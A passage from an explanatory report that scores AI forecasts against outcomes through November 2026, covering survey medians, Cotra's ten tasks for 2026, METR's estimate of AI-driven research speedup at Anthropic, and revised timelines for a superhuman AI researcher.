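She nevertheless finished third out of 421 survey respondents. Epoch AI reviewed the respondents' forecasts and found much the same errors. The median forecast for revenue was $16 billion. The median for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, while the actual result was 81%. The median for RE-Bench, the machine-learning research problems used in the *AI 2027* models, was almost exactly right. OpenAI raised its rating of biological, chemical and nuclear risk to "high", which forecasters had given only a 30% chance. They also expected 2% of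 Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The respondents underestimated revenue by half, even though most of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by the 2030s. Those who expected this by 2030 answered the survey about as accurately as those who expected it later, so accuracy on one-year forecasts gave no reason to prefer either group's long-range dates.

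For 2026 Cotra added ten concrete tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier ones by the end of the year, and about 20% for each of five harder ones. In August she scored them early, with help from two AI models, on Planned Obsolescence:

| Field | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
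| Logistics | Organize a child's party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | On track | A film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A very good ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

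She concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still turn out well calibrated, because they imply that AI will complete four easier tasks and one harder one by December. She noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which probably favours AI.

Her revenue forecast for 2026 looks too low again. She predicted $110 billion for the three companies by December, but Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Superforecasters had expected those two to reach $90 billion by the end of the year. Todd guessed $225 billion for leading AI companies, which he thinks may be too high.

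Forecasts about mathematics were much further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians haven't confirmed the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He says his forecasts on other questions were too slow because he hedged between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and the fast one continued.

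### November 2026

On 5 November METR released a report on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

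In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. If they are right, reality reached that level 19 months after *AI 2027* was published, while the scenario reaches it after 24. That is a pace of about 126%, on a subject that had scored 17% in February.

The group's formal model did much worse. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, it had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. If nobody deliberately slows development, all the authors now expect 2027 to bring a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

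To get new dates, they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves particular caution because it relies on the few remaining runs of a model that had just failed. They looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

Informal judgment hadn't done well either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thought they should have expected more, since Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in a document released six weeks earlier. Still, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027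 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

The evidence is also hard to check. Anthropic redacted the most important parts of the report, and critics doubt that METR can be independent while it needs the company's cooperation. At the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2, which Greenblatt expected, so the result would be much less surprising.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The tasks AI could reliably finish at these companies were much shorter than in *AI 2027* or on METR's tests, and between June and October their length at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either trend. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. His data come from different companies, and he measures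 task length while METR estimated the speed of progress, so both could be right. But a forecast that uses task length to predict when research will be automated works only if task length and the speed of progress rise together.

Lifland's own scoring shows that the question is still unsettled. In August he compared his judgment from the time of *AI 2027*, that superhuman coders would arrive in 2030, with his model's date of December 2028. He thought his judgment looked more accurate. Three months later he expected AI to replace even the best human researchers in 2027. If that newer forecast is right, both earlier dates were too late, and the model's was closer.
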